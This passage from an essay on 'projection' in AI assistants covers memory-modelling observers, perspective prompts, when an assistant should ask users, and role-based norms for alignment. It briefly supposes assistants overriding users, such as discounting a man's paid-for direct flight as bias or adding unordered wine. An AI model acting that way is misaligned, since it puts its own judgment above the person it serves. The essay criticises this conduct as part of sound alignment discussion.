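It could also make projection worse. A judge that compares options by expected value might decide that fear had biased the man who paid £60 extra for a direct flight, and discount the one choice that showed what he wanted. The researchers could specify better answers to their test questions in advance, but they can't do that for a taste for direct flights. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and say they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational, but the judge still has to recognise those cases.

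### Modelling what someone has forgotten

An AI that discounts a strange choice loses whatever it could have learned from it. It can instead work out what the person must have believed for the choice to make sense. Someone who has lost her phone may search a room again because she has forgotten checking it, not because she likes the room.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) built this idea into an observer of simulated people. Each simulated person had to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. At every step, a memory of the object had a fixed chance of vanishing. People with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the goal. Those with a 40% chance of forgetting looked for longer, and those with a 70% chance sometimes turned back to check. People who instantly forgot everything guessed without looking.

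The observer knew the layout and how memories vanish, but not how forgetful each person was. It kept many guesses about the person's forgetfulness and current memories, and gave more weight to those that best predicted the next step. After 45 steps, its average error in estimating forgetfulness had fallen by 90%.

Zhu and colleagues then gave an assistant the same ability. The assistant could do nothing, remind the person what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. It mostly left people with good memories alone and reminded moderately forgetful people, usually just before they had to choose a direction. It gave directions to people who forgot things almost immediately.

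This reduces one kind of projection, because the assistant no longer assumes that people remember as much as it does. But it still assumes that they act sensibly on what they remember. If someone turned back out of anxiety, it would conclude that they had forgotten something. It also knew from the start that everyone wanted to reach the matching object. Because the simulated people followed the rules that the observer assumed, the experiment couldn't show what happens when real people don't follow them.

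Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a list of known biases is only as complete as present-day psychology, so an AI that relies on such a list may miss something important. They favour models in which people do the best they can with limited time, attention and memory, since a few such limits might explain many biases. Zhu and colleagues' observer is an example of this kind of model, with a single limit.

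### Prompts that ask for another perspective

The easiest remedy is to tell a model whose point of view to take. Such a prompt can help it use what it has learned about similar people, but can't add knowledge it lacks.

Bini and colleagues showed that one instruction can change a model's answers considerably, although they wanted the answers to be more rational rather than more human. Telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility made their answers more rational and less human. Adding advice on avoiding biases made the prompt ineffective, perhaps because it gave the models too much to process. So a longer and more careful instruction isn't necessarily better.

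Prompting models to answer as ordinary people would has had mixed results. Asking for the average person's answer moved GPT-5's answers only about halfway towards people's in the violin task, and asking for human-like decisions made some overgenerous models even more generous. A useful test would check whether, across several models with different tastes, the prompt makes forecasts depend less on those tastes. A prompt that only made every forecast less rational could improve the average score without reducing projection.

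### Asking the person

Often an assistant can simply ask, as long as it is uncertain enough to see the point. Suppose the booking assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the man would be happy with the connecting flight, which would leave him £60 better off. There is a 20% chance that missing the dinner would be as bad for him as losing £2,000, in which case the connecting flight leaves him £140 worse off. If it books without asking, the expected benefit is

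0.8 × £60 − 0.2 × £140 = £20.

If the AI asks first and the user answers accurately, it books the connecting flight only when that suits him, and the expected benefit is 0.8 × £60 = £48. That is £28 more than without asking, which far outweighs the trouble of answering.

Now suppose the assistant projects and is 99% sure that he will choose as it would. The question then seems worth only 0.01 × £140 = £1.40, so the assistant doesn't bother him with it. Projection does harm here by making the assistant too confident to ask a question that could easily have corrected its mistake. The models that Hosseini and colleagues tested had a similar problem. They seldom noticed that someone's stated preferences left a question open.

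An answer isn't always accurate, however. The smoker would answer differently in the evening than with a packet in her hand, and the nurse would name a different price before her shift than after it, so the assistant has to decide when to ask and which answer to trust. Asking also does less good if the assistant interprets the answer through its own assumptions. Spouses who had discussed their treatment wishes predicted each other's choices no better than those who hadn't. Some people in Fell's study also adopted their agent's opinion, so an assistant should ask before showing its own guess.

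### Giving an AI a role instead of a guess about preferences

All these remedies try to improve the AI's picture of what someone wants, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers rely too heavily on such pictures. They call the usual approach "preferentist". It treats people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and treats an AI as aligned if it satisfies those preferences.

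One objection is that people often have no complete ranking of preferences for an AI to discover. A woman may have no fixed rate at which she would trade time with her father for a higher salary. She works out what she prefers when she has to decide, using reasons and values that a single number can't capture. Her preferences may also change, or differ between home and work, which leaves it unclear which ones an AI should satisfy.

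Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead follow norms suited to its role. A system with a narrow job would follow standards for that job, and a general-purpose assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. They propose that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards, which could differ between systems.

This norm could prevent several of the harms that projection causes, because it limits how an AI can act on a mistaken belief about someone. A good travel agent books the flight the customer asked for and mentions the cheaper one, without needing to work out whether he really wants to fly direct. A good grocery assistant doesn't add wine that nobody ordered, whatever it believes about the customer.

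Many roles still require a judgement about what a particular person wants. The rule that a surrogate must choose as the patient would have chosen is the kind of norm Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind, and surrogates who try to follow it still project. A norm that tells an assistant to ask when it is unsure doesn't help when the assistant is confident but mistaken. Words such as "reasonable" and "helpful" also have to be interpreted, and an AI that interprets them for people could read its own standards into them. Negotiation can settle some of these disputes in advance, but when a patient can't speak and has left no instructions, someone still has to work out what she would have wanted.
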